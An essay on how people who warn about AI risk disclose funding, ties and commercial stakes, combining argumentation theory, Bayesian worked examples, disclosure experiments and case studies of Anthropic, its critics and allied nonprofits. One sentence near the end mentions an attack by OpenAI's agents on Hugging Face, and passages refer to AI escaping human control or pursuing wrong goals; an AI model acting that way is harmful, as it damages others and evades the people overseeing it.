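*It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (Krabbe and Walton 1993) gives an example in which Wilma argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem, and Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's remark is useful, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about the company, but they warn that people easily overrate such remarks. Wilma now has a challenge to answer, and she can do so, for example by granting that people would expect a coal director to play down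 acid rain and then pointing to an independent agency that reached the same conclusion. If Bob insisted that nothing a coal director says could ever count, he would shut her out of the discussion, which philosophers call poisoning the well.

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock argues that people who allege bias hardly ever claim that it proves their opponent wrong, and only mean to put listeners on their guard. One of his examples is a scientist who told an audience that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. The scientist agreed when Hitchcock suggested that this was a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully. That reading seems too charitable, because when the scientist was first asked what he meant, he said that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Listeners may also give an attack more weight than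 they should. In *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, Yap argues that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

In *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, Bondy (2015) distinguishes rebutting a claim, which gives a reason to think it false, from undercutting it, which removes a reason to think it true. Suppose the engineer from the earlier sections says that a crack in the dam has doubled in length since last year, and that a crack growing this fast will breach the dam. Her firm's repair business is a reason not to accept the measurement on her word alone, but it doesn't show that the crack is stable. It also has no bearing on whether a crack growing that fast would breach the dam, which other engineers can work out for themselves.

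An argument may also depend on an unstated premise that the speaker has left nothing important out. Bondy attributes this point to Bowell and Kingsbury (2013). If the engineer publishes her readings from one wall but not the other three, the town can check every number and still have good reason to wonder about her motives. An interest therefore matters less when the speaker releases all the data, or when somebody else collected it.

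### The calculation

As an invented example of how an interest affects a warning, suppose that 20 of every 100 dams like this one are dangerous. The state inspector, who gains nothing from repairs, would warn about 80% of the dangerous dams and 10% of the safe ones. The engineer, who is keener to find faults, would warn about 90% of the dangerous dams and 45% of the safe ones.

| | Inspector | Engineer |
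|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings, from 20 dangerous dams | 16 | 18 |
| False alarms, from 80 safe dams | 8 | 36 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 16/24, or 67% | 18/54, or 33% |

This is Bayes' rule. With $D$ for danger and $W$ for a warning,

$$P(D \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(W \mid D)\,P(D) + P(W \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

The engineer misses fewer dangerous dams than the inspector, but her warning is weaker evidence because she would so often give it even if the dam were safe. It still raises the probability of danger from 20% to 33%, so a critic who wants the town to ignore her altogether goes too far. Ignoring her would be right only if she were equally likely to warn about safe and dangerous dams.

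When the engineer discloses her firm's business, the town learns that it should use her column of the table, not the inspector's. If residents had thought the speaker was equally likely to be like the inspector or like the engineer, they should have put the chance of danger at 44% (34 correct warnings out of 78). The disclosure should lower that to 33%, however much they admire her for making it.

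Disclosing an interest might still make a warning more credible. Engineers who do so may be more careful than others and raise false alarms only 30% of the time, in which case her warning would have a 43% chance of being right. But a careless engineer can easily make the same disclosure, and the more people know that the tactic works, the less they should conclude from it.

Evidence that doesn't depend on her makes a larger difference. If the inspector examines the dam separately and also warns of danger, the probability rises from 33% to 80%.

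### How biased are interested sources?

Nobody knows how often an interest skews warnings of disaster, but medicine has some evidence on research that favours a sponsor. Healio's *Industry-funded meta-analyses more likely to have favorable conclusions* (2023) reports a study in which 7 of 9 industry-funded meta-analyses reached favourable conclusions, compared with 30 of 63 without industry funding. Nine is too few to support a firm conclusion, but the difference appeared even though many of the meta-analyses had disclosed their funding.

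*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, compares similar trials of the same treatments, which is a fairer test. In its preliminary results, commercial funding exaggerated the benefit by about 10% on the odds scale. If independent trials put the odds of a bad outcome at 0.80 times the usual level, commercial ones would put them at 0.72.

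The gap between industry-funded and other studies can be much wider where researchers have more freedom. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, combined medical reviews and found that among observational studies, which have no random assignment, the odds of a significant result that suited the sponsor were 22 times as high with industry funding. The difference was much smaller among randomised trials. A warning about an unprecedented danger relies even more on judgement than an observational study, so an interest could affect it a great deal.

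Barrios and colleagues also surveyed economists and members of the American public, who read a research finding, rated how much they believed it, and then learned about a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28% on average. The researchers calculated that a paper with a conflict was worth 39% less than the same paper without one. The discount ranged from 13% for authors with a history of publishing similar results to 58% when the company that supplied the data kept the right to review the paper. The method may exaggerate these figures, because asking people whether a conflict changes their opinion suggests that it should.

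### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Funders may choose people who already agree with them, though critics often assume that a funder bought the speaker's opinion. Barrios and colleagues give the example of a drug company that keeps a consultant because of earlier results that suited it. A donor who worries about AI will presumably look for researchers who worry about it too, so a grant may not have changed what those researchers think.

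Selection creates a different problem because it affects which people listeners hear. Suppose 100 engineers examine the dam, and 80 would judge it dangerous if it were, but only 10 would if it were safe. A repair company pays ten of the worried engineers to tour the region. The town will hear ten sincere warnings whether the dam is dangerous or safe, so residents can't learn anything about its safety from the number of warnings. They need to know what the other 90 engineers concluded.

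It helps to know what a speaker said before being paid. If the engineer was worried about the dam before her firm hired her, the firm can't have bought that opinion. But her salary might still stop her from changing her mind, and her earlier statements can't rule this out.

Barrios and colleagues found that a consulting fee of $10,000 lowered trust by 37% and a fee of $1 million by 44%. They take the small difference as a sign that bias comes from motivated reasoning rather than from researchers selling their results. The small difference fits equally well with companies choosing experts whose views they expect to like, since even a small fee can show that expectation. The survey measured what people believe about bias rather than how biased the researchers were.

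### Two readings of a company's warning

The calculation also assumes that listeners know whether the speaker gains or loses by giving the warning, but they may not when an AI company warns about AI. The warning could be hype, since suggesting that a product is dangerous implies that it is powerful, or a bid for regulatory capture, as Sacks said of Anthropic. It could also hurt the company by frightening customers and inviting rules that the company must obey.

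Krabbe and Walton describe a similar trap for Wilma, which they call the Houtlosser Dilemma. If she plays down acid rain, critics will call her biased. If she says it is serious, they will ask why she works for a coal company. AI companies face the same two replies, the second being "if it's so dangerous, why are you building it?" Krabbe and Walton's solution is to allow both criticisms but let Wilma answer them.

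The two readings can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a company that gains from alarm behaves like the engineer, so its warning raises a 20% probability to 33%. A company that loses by warning might warn in 50% of real cases and 5% of false ones, so its warning would raise the same 20% to 71%. A listener who thought the two kinds of company equally common should settle on 41%. That is nearer to 33% because companies that gain from alarm warn more often, so a warning is some evidence that the company gains from it.

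Listeners can judge a company's warning better by looking at what the company wants and who would pay for it than by settling halfway between trust and dismissal. A call for expensive licences that only large firms can afford fits the suspicion that the company wants regulation to keep out smaller competitors. A company that delays its own product loses sales, so its warning is harder to explain by self-interest. Some critics treat a company's warnings as hype and its reassurances as a cover-up. If the company would warn equally often whether or not the danger were real, listeners should ignore its warnings, but they should not treat its reassurances as evidence of danger.

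### Can disclosure make things worse?

So far the calculation has assumed that disclosing an interest doesn't change the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that it can. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes their experiment with 147 students. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when the estimates were accurate, while others earned more when the estimates were too high. Some estimators whose advisers gained from high estimates were told so in large type.

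| | Advisers gain from accuracy | Gain from high estimates, undisclosed | Gain from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the estimates grew by only about $2.50. Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel free to mislead listeners who have been warned (moral licensing).

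The harm to estimators is less clear than it appears from the table. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, so the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right, though estimates varied more from person to person. Nearly everyone undervalued the coins, and the inflated advice happened to cancel that out. Cain acknowledged the problem and ran a second experiment with 261 people and real house prices in Pittsburgh. Average advice rose from about $236,000 without disclosure to $255,000 with it, for houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average.

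FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful repeat of the house experiment, which Sunita Sah published in 2019. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed the advisees' estimates or made them discount the advice more. When she pooled the two studies, however, advisees earned less with disclosure.

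In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was far too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, but it pulled their answers just as strongly as the others'. Disclosure can even raise trust when it shouldn't, because people may take it as a sign of expertise, according to *The paradox of disclosure*. If the engineer mentions her firm's repair business, residents may mainly conclude that she knows about dams.

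Other experiments found that disclosure can reduce bias. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) report that Koch and Schmidt found this when listeners learned how good earlier advice had been and advisers could build a reputation, and that Church and Kuang found it when listeners could punish bad advice. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where people expected advisers to put clients first, and increased it where they expected self-interest. Cain and Banker object that the advisers in such experiments were often plainly lying, whereas most real bias is unintentional. Cain is defending his own research, but the objection seems right for people who warn of disasters. Most of them presumably believe what they say, and the public may wait decades to find out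 whether they were right.

These experiments still differ from stealing thunder because the advisers had to disclose, nobody else was arguing with them, and the conflict was a direct payment for misleading one person. The risk is exaggeration. If the engineer felt free to overstate the danger after disclosing her interest, and warned about 95% of dangerous dams and 65% of safe ones, a dam she warned about would have only a 27% chance of being dangerous. She can guard against this by writing down her estimate of the danger before she decides how to disclose her interest.

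### Acts that tell listeners more than words

An act is strong evidence of sincerity if insincere people are much less likely than sincere people to do it. Suppose that 50 of 100 employees who give warnings believe what they say and 50 don't. If 30 of the sincere ones and 20 of the insincere ones disclose their shares, an employee who discloses is 60% likely to be sincere. If 10 of the sincere ones and only one of the insincere ones give up their shares, an employee who does so is 91% likely to be sincere. An employee who keeps the shares is still 45% likely to be sincere. Most sincere people have mortgages and may need the money, so keeping shares is only weak evidence of insincerity.

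Unlike disclosure, giving up equity removes an interest. But it shows only that money isn't behind the warning. A sincere person can still be wrong, and someone who becomes well known for a warning has a new reason to stand by it. The size of the sacrifice also matters, since a founder with other wealth may barely notice the loss.

Refusing funds works similarly, except that nobody sees the refusal unless the speaker can document it. The prospect of disclosure may encourage people to refuse, since Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* that it led advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. But Cain's dissertation warns that a disclosure rule can lead people to avoid only the technical conditions that trigger it. A researcher might turn down a company's grant and take the same money through an intermediary.

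Accepting an outside audit is different because it gives listeners another source, as the inspector does for the town, whether or not it shows that the speaker is sincere. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust in a paper rose by 12% when the company that supplied the data waived its right to review the results, and fell by 52% when it kept that right. An AI company could similarly let outsiders test its models and publish their findings without its permission.

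But auditors can have interests of their own. Cain recalls that Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, failed to correct or expose accounts that overstated profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2000, many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients. Listeners should ask who pays the auditor and whether the company can end the contract if it dislikes the findings.

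## What have AI risk communicators been accused of, and what had they disclosed?

Critics have accused people who warn about AI of wanting rules that shut out competitors, of speaking for donors with an agenda, and of belonging to a small circle who employ, fund and marry one another. Companies, charities and donors had already published many of the facts behind these charges in announcements, grant lists and web pages, but few people who hear a warning look there.

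### Anthropic and regulatory capture

Sacks had attacked Anthropic before his October 2025 reply to Clark. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring chronology, starts with a May 2025 podcast in which Sacks said the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept making headlines with the most sensational version of a legitimate concern. He agreed that AI might escape human control or destroy many jobs, but he thought Anthropic's claims went beyond the evidence and suspected "an agenda". So anyone who spoke for Anthropic that autumn could expect people in Washington to hear its motives questioned, which strengthened the case for disclosure.

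Clark gave his essay as a talk at a conference in Berkeley before publishing it in his newsletter on 13 October. He was open about where he worked. In the middle of his warning, he mentioned that "we" had launched a new model the month before and called it excellent at coding. But he never said how rules might help the company.

Clark's essay helps critics most near the end, where he writes that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". A reader who already suspects Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation will read this as a plan. His best defence is that, in the same passage, he urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to mental health and children, and publish details about systems that pursue the wrong goals. Those duties would fall on Anthropic too. This doesn't fully answer Sacks, who complained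 that large companies can carry such duties more easily than startups.

Sacks's post prompted Amodei to publish a statement on 21 October, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei didn't name Sacks but wrote that there had been an uptick in "inaccurate claims" about the company's positions. He listed areas of agreement with the administration, including a $200 million defence agreement. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company.

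Amodei's strongest point concerned SB 53, a California measure that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had supported the exemption to protect startups and had proposed an early version of it. Anyone can check the exemption, and a company that wanted to crush startups would be unlikely to ask for it.

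Even with the exemption, a law like this could favour Anthropic over its smaller established rivals, which is a narrower version of the charge. Suppose that complying costs every covered company $5 million a year (an invented figure). Anthropic, whose revenue Amodei put at a yearly rate of $7 billion, would spend 0.07% of it. A company that had just reached $500 million would spend 1%, 14 times the share. Startups would pay nothing. At these sums the advantage would be slight, but SB 53 was only one measure, and Sacks had blamed Anthropic for a "frenzy" of state regulation.

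Amodei also argued from self-interest, writing that tens of thousands of startups buy Anthropic's products, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This is an unusual reply to an attack on one's motives because it offers a different commercial motive, and it is easier to believe than a claim of pure goodwill. But other startups train models that compete with Anthropic's, and rules on training could burden them without affecting its customers.

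In December 2025 Amodei went to Washington to meet administration officials and senators from both parties (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*), but the dispute resumed. By June 2026 Anthropic was asking governments to regulate AI models at least as seriously as cars, aircraft and drugs. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* describes a second cynical reading that had spread in Silicon Valley, that the warnings are excellent advertising even if no law ever passes.

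Newcomer argues that the warnings work as marketing because they are sincere. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI from the start, and its support for regulation helps it recruit researchers who share the worry. That is plausible, but it doesn't help an outsider decide who is right, because if sincerity is good for business, a calculating company will issue the same warnings as a sincere one.

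In August 2026 Sacks criticised a proposal for an industry body that would test models before release. Its backers compared it to FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and said the self-regulation was cover for a new government agency. He predicted "pure regulatory capture". He also predicted that approval would take years and let China win. That second prediction could be right even if Amodei had nothing to gain, so disclosing his interests would not answer it.

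### A call to slow down, and a share sale

The charge became harder to answer in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies slow the improvement of their models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with China. By then, Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft of the filing it needed to sell shares to the public, as Outlook India pointed out in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

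Amodei wrote that Anthropic publicises AI's risks even when this "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and that it has tried to put "prudence over profit". Mentioning the accusations looks like inoculation, but he answered them only with a statement of the company's intentions, which readers can't check. He came closer to disclosing an interest when he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a critic would read it as a description of what Anthropic stands to gain.

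The most serious criticism came from Karpf (2026), who thinks, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay would help Anthropic, because the government would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Proving his sincerity would not answer this argument, so Amodei would have to show that the rules are good ones or support some that would hurt Anthropic. Townhall's columnist suggested one such rule, product liability, and said the essay leaves it out. Audits cost a large company little relative to its size, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does.

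In his 13 September post, which Townhall reproduces, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for new laws. He argued that they could face huge lawsuits if a model enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers dislike unpredictable products. He wrote that slowing down voluntarily would earn them goodwill for the next conversation, and that if they didn't slow down, he would conclude they had wanted regulatory capture all along.

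A company that sincerely fears its own models might still refuse to slow down alone, because it expects a rival to build the same thing anyway. Refusing is therefore consistent with either sincerity or greed, although slowing down alone would be good evidence of sincerity. Amodei did commit Anthropic to using outside evaluators without waiting for other companies.

Sacks then made a different criticism. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that he told CBS News it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company if he thought AI would end humanity. Sacks wanted Amodei to explain how Anthropic could make AI safe, or leave the job to someone else. Disclosing a financial interest can't answer this complaint, which is that Amodei's actions don't match what he says.

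President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* responds by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw a national motive, claiming that the plan would hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies" and preserve American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei had written that he wanted to keep the American lead. This is one of the few clear examples of a critic attacking an interest even though the speaker had declared it in the warning itself.

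In October Amodei had a more detailed argument with Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that helped to shape California's AI laws. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists both men's points. Calvin's include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't assure safety. He also pointed to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would override significant parts of state law and which he thought made blocking a dangerous system very hard. The bill is probably the best single piece of evidence for anyone who suspects regulatory capture, because Anthropic helped to write the federal rules that would replace the state ones. But Amodei had said publicly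 a year earlier that he preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

Amodei answered by citing sacrifices Anthropic had made. It had delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the Department of War, refused to sell to companies based in China and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He granted that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The newsletter judged that the sacrifices were substantial and the motives weren't sinister, but that in several cases considerations the public couldn't see had forced Anthropic's decision. Outsiders can't give full credit for a sacrifice when they don't know what the alternative was.

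A month later, Amodei (2026) volunteered in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that there was "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, because leading the industry gives it more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He added that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. His admission of the tension is franker than anything in Clark's essay, but it concerns the strategy's side effects, and critics were mostly asking who would profit from the rules.

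### Employees who speak out

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon posted that Anthropic, which he had just left, and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. The post had 123 million views within a day. Besides the scholarship and funding links that the Townhall column listed, critics found signs of a planned campaign. *The Wall Street Journal* published its story roughly 18 minutes before the post, so somebody must have briefed the paper. *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) adds that later reporting revealed a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon.

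The planning doesn't show whether Coxon believed what he wrote. People who expect a fight with a large company often prepare the press, and they can still be sincere. But readers who took the post for a spontaneous outburst learned about the planning from someone else, as in the exposed condition of a stealing-thunder experiment. Coxon could have prevented the surprise with one sentence saying that he had spoken to a newspaper and had help with publicity.

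Amuse on X's *Follow the Power* raises a better objection, about evidence. Coxon produced no internal document and revealed no hidden incident. When *WIRED* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." His warning was a forecast of what competition might do to the company. That affects how much to believe him, because a forecast depends on judgement and he had worked there for four months at most. The critics counted his answer to *WIRED* only against him, but it also weakened his own case, which is usually a reason to trust someone. A person trying to damage Anthropic would have said yes.

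According to NDTV, he left Anthropic after a short stay, before any of his shares had vested (become his to keep) and when the company was about to offer its shares to the public. This is evidence that he didn't speak out to enrich himself through Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out other rewards, such as attention or a job with a campaign group.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case shows that a sacrifice protects a speaker against only one kind of accusation. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although under its exit terms he could lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said that it would not take such shares back. In 2026 he was among the first to spread Coxon's post, and critics attacked him over the donors to the AI Futures Project, which he now leads.

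Some people give warnings without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), endorsed Coxon's message 83 minutes after it appeared. He put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10%. His employer was already public knowledge, so he didn't need to disclose it. A critic can still call him part of the company's marketing, and a supporter can reply that few marketing departments would publish that estimate, particularly just before a share sale.

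### Money from donors

Critics also examined the funding of the groups that amplified Coxon. The first three people to share his post were Calvin, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network. Amuse on X reports grants recommended in 2025 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The fund recommended $516,000 for Encode AI, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and over $2 million for the AI Futures Project, more than $4 million in all. The link to Wildeford is weaker than it appears, since the grant was for the AI Policy Institute and he is at the AI Policy Network.

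The strongest evidence for the critics is that the same man owned part of Anthropic and paid groups that were calling for AI regulation. If the rules favour Anthropic, his shares gain value. Townhall's columnist goes further and says the people who own Anthropic fund the movement demanding its regulation. The column says Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Amuse on X says Tallinn led it and Moskovitz took part.

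The fund lists the grants publicly, and the AI Futures Project names the fund as a principal source of its money. Amuse on X concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post, but says a citizen should ask about these groups' independence before asking about their ideas. That order is wrong for any claim the citizen can check.

Calvin's behaviour is good evidence against the claim that the grants buy loyalty to Anthropic. A month after he shared Coxon's post, he was publicly attacking Anthropic's draft bill, its spending and its weakened safety commitments, which a front for the company would be unlikely to do. His behaviour is weaker evidence against the suspicion that donors choose groups that already want strict regulation and so make that opinion sound more common than it is. Calvin attacked Anthropic for doing too little, a criticism such donors would welcome.

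In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several nonprofit groups that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, to find out whether Musk was behind them. Both groups said that he wasn't funding them. So within about a year, Encode was accused both of working for Musk and of belonging to a network around Anthropic's investors. Publishing a list of donors would help against the first accusation by showing that Musk isn't on it, but it supplied the evidence for the second.

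Wilcox points out that Moskovitz's philanthropy also helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows in newsrooms including *The Guardian* and *Fast Company* and offers institutions grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more. He says that the public has every reason to ask who finances coverage of the industry. That is fair, since readers of a fellow's article may never visit the centre's website. But Wilcox infers from this funding that there is a "well-funded ecosystem" that benefits Anthropic, and a grant shows only that bias is possible. To show that the coverage was biased, he would need to compare the fellows' articles with other journalists' articles on the same events.

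### Friends, spouses and effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of its members came to regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and several of Anthropic's early backers and staff came from these circles. Newcomer treats this background as evidence that the company is sincere, because its founders held these worries before they could profit from them. Wilcox finds the same background alarming and calls the movement bizarre and left-wing. Readers in the Dr. Lohr experiments were similarly divided over a personal connection.

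The most specific accusation about personal ties concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. The foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The magazine complains that the case for using evaluators like METR omits these ties.

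Open Philanthropy disclosed the family tie in 2017, when it gave a large grant to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked. It stated on its public page about the grant that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. This was a model disclosure for people who read grant pages, but nine years later it was of little use to someone who first learned of the marriage from a magazine article about METR.

METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies didn't cover its other ties, so critics asked about donors and spouses. Sacks said that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Karpf passes on the writer SE Gyges's objection that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. The threat to access is more important than the marriage, because an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be polite to it, whatever their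 personal ties.

Karpf adds that pay would create another tie. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them to eventually apply for jobs there. Anthropic has since also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years according to The American Conservative. Accenture has fewer social ties to Anthropic's founders, but receiving $200 million a year from the company it inspects is a clearer conflict of interest than anything critics have alleged about METR.

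Some journalists make a habit of such disclosures. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter *Platformer* and co-hosts a podcast, has regularly told his audience since 2025 that his partner works at Anthropic. Because he repeats this alongside his coverage, most readers learn it from him, whereas a separate page on the website might not reach them. But regular readers may stop noticing it.

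The table lists the main cases, including where the awkward fact was public before critics used it and the best answer to the charge.

| Messenger | What critics pointed to | Already public? | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2025 | Anthropic's gain from regulation | His employer was in the essay, the gain wasn't | He asked for duties that would bind Anthropic |
| Amodei, 2026 | The coming share sale | Yes, the company had reported its draft filing | Decisions that cost Anthropic revenue |
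| Coxon | Planned publicity and little time at Anthropic | Later reporting revealed the publicity firm | He left before his equity vested |
| AI Futures Project | Money from an Anthropic investor's fund | Yes, on the group's and the fund's own lists | Its leader had put his OpenAI shares at risk |
| Encode | Money from the same fund | Yes, on the fund's list | It campaigns against Anthropic's draft bill |
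| METR | Donors and family ties | The marriage, on a 2017 grant page | It takes no money from AI companies |

### Did any of this change what the public believes?

Nobody seems to have tested how people respond to a warning about AI when the person giving it volunteers their own stake. Surveys often ask whether people trust AI companies to behave responsibly, but someone who doesn't could easily still believe a company that calls its own product dangerous.

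The public dispute instead offers commentary and view counts. Alberto describes reactions to Amodei's September essay that range from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the complaint that slowing down is nowhere near enough. These are the opinions of people who write about AI, so they don't show how common each view is among everyone else. Coxon's post eventually drew 165 million views, according to a Townhall column, but people also look at things they disbelieve. The column adds that 76% of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted him were foreign, which is some evidence of who spread the post but not of whether American readers trusted it.

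These cases can't show what effect disclosure had. There is only one Clark essay, so nobody can compare its reception with that of a version in which he described Anthropic's commercial interest. The examples are also a skewed sample, since each is here only because somebody attacked it. Suppose that 100 people warn about AI, that 20 of them disclose a stake and 80 don't, and that critics attack half of each group. Anyone who collected the attacks would find 10 targets who had disclosed and 40 who hadn't, so disclosure would seem to offer protection even though it made no difference.

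Critics also choose their targets for reasons that have little to do with candour. Amodei runs one of the most valuable AI companies and was asking for new laws weeks before an election, so Sacks and others would very likely have attacked him whatever he disclosed. Several other events occurred in the same months, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, which made warnings about AI easier to believe. So if trust in Amodei rose or fell that autumn, nobody could say how much of the change came from his candour about Anthropic.

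## How can an AI risk communicator disclose funding, ties and commercial stakes?

An AI risk communicator can disclose a stake in a few sentences within the warning. They can name the stake, give a figure for it, say which way it might bias them, mention any safeguard, and point to evidence that listeners can check. Experiments support some of this advice, but most of those experiments studied people who had done something wrong. The rest of the advice comes from other fields or is guesswork.

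In the table, "tested" means experiments on volunteering damaging facts have compared the options, though none involved a speaker with a stake in AI. "Inferred" means the advice rests on research or practice in another field. The table is for speakers who have already decided to disclose, a decision that depends partly on how likely the facts are to come out anyway.

| Choice | Advice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
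| Which stakes | The one that should most change how listeners weigh the warning, then any others that bear on it | Inferred |
| How precisely | A name, and a figure if money is involved | Tested for misconduct, inferred for money |
| Whether to explain the disclosure | One short, true reason | Tested |
| How early | Before critics raise it | Tested |
| Where in the message | Before the recommendation that it could bias | Guess |
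| In what place | In the speech, article or testimony, with a full list on a website | Guess |
| How long | Three to five sentences | Inferred |
| Whether to mention critics | Only if the audience has heard the charge or soon will | Inferred |

### Which stakes, and in how much detail

Scientists have the most practice at disclosing their interests. In *Complete financial disclosure for improved transparency in nutrition communication*, Reynolds and Soedamah-Muthu (2025) propose an order of disclosure for people who speak or write about nutrition. Income connected with the topic comes first, starting with the largest source. Grants whose funder had any say in the work come next, then other support, patents and money that goes to family members. They would include all relevant past funding, however small, but leave out irrelevant funding because a long list hides the items that matter. They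 would list non-financial ties separately for the same reason. An AI communicator who follows this order would mention a salary or shares before membership of a community.

One of their rules suits AI communicators badly. They would list a grant in the acknowledgments instead of the disclosures if the funder had no role in designing, analysing or publishing the work, because they see no competing interest there. But when one donor provides most of a nonprofit's money, the grant belongs in the disclosures even if the donor has no such role, because the nonprofit needs the donor to renew it and the donor may have chosen the group for its opinions.

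Nguyen and colleagues found that detailed confessions protected a speaker's reputation better than vague ones, which is a reason to give names and figures. Disclosing a large sum may also damage trust little more than disclosing a small one, as Barrios and colleagues found in a survey about consulting fees. A speaker who says "some industry funding" to avoid stating a large sum probably preserves little trust and leaves listeners to imagine the amount.

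A disclosure can also state what role the funder had in the work, so that readers don't have to wonder. *Transparency of research practices in cardiovascular literature* praises a statement in which a doctor names the organisation that supports him and adds that it had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

A speaker should disclose only real stakes. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that denial may work better than stealing thunder when an accusation is weak, because a confession removes any doubt that the accusation is true.

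### Explaining the disclosure

The experiment about Brian, the politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation, is the most relevant to wording. The table gives the students' ratings, from 1 to 9, for all five versions of the story. In every version, the students read that he had returned the money.

| What students read | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A committee revealed the donation | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
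| Brian revealed it | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| Brian also said why he was disclosing it | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Brian also said how he had found it | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| Brian said both | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

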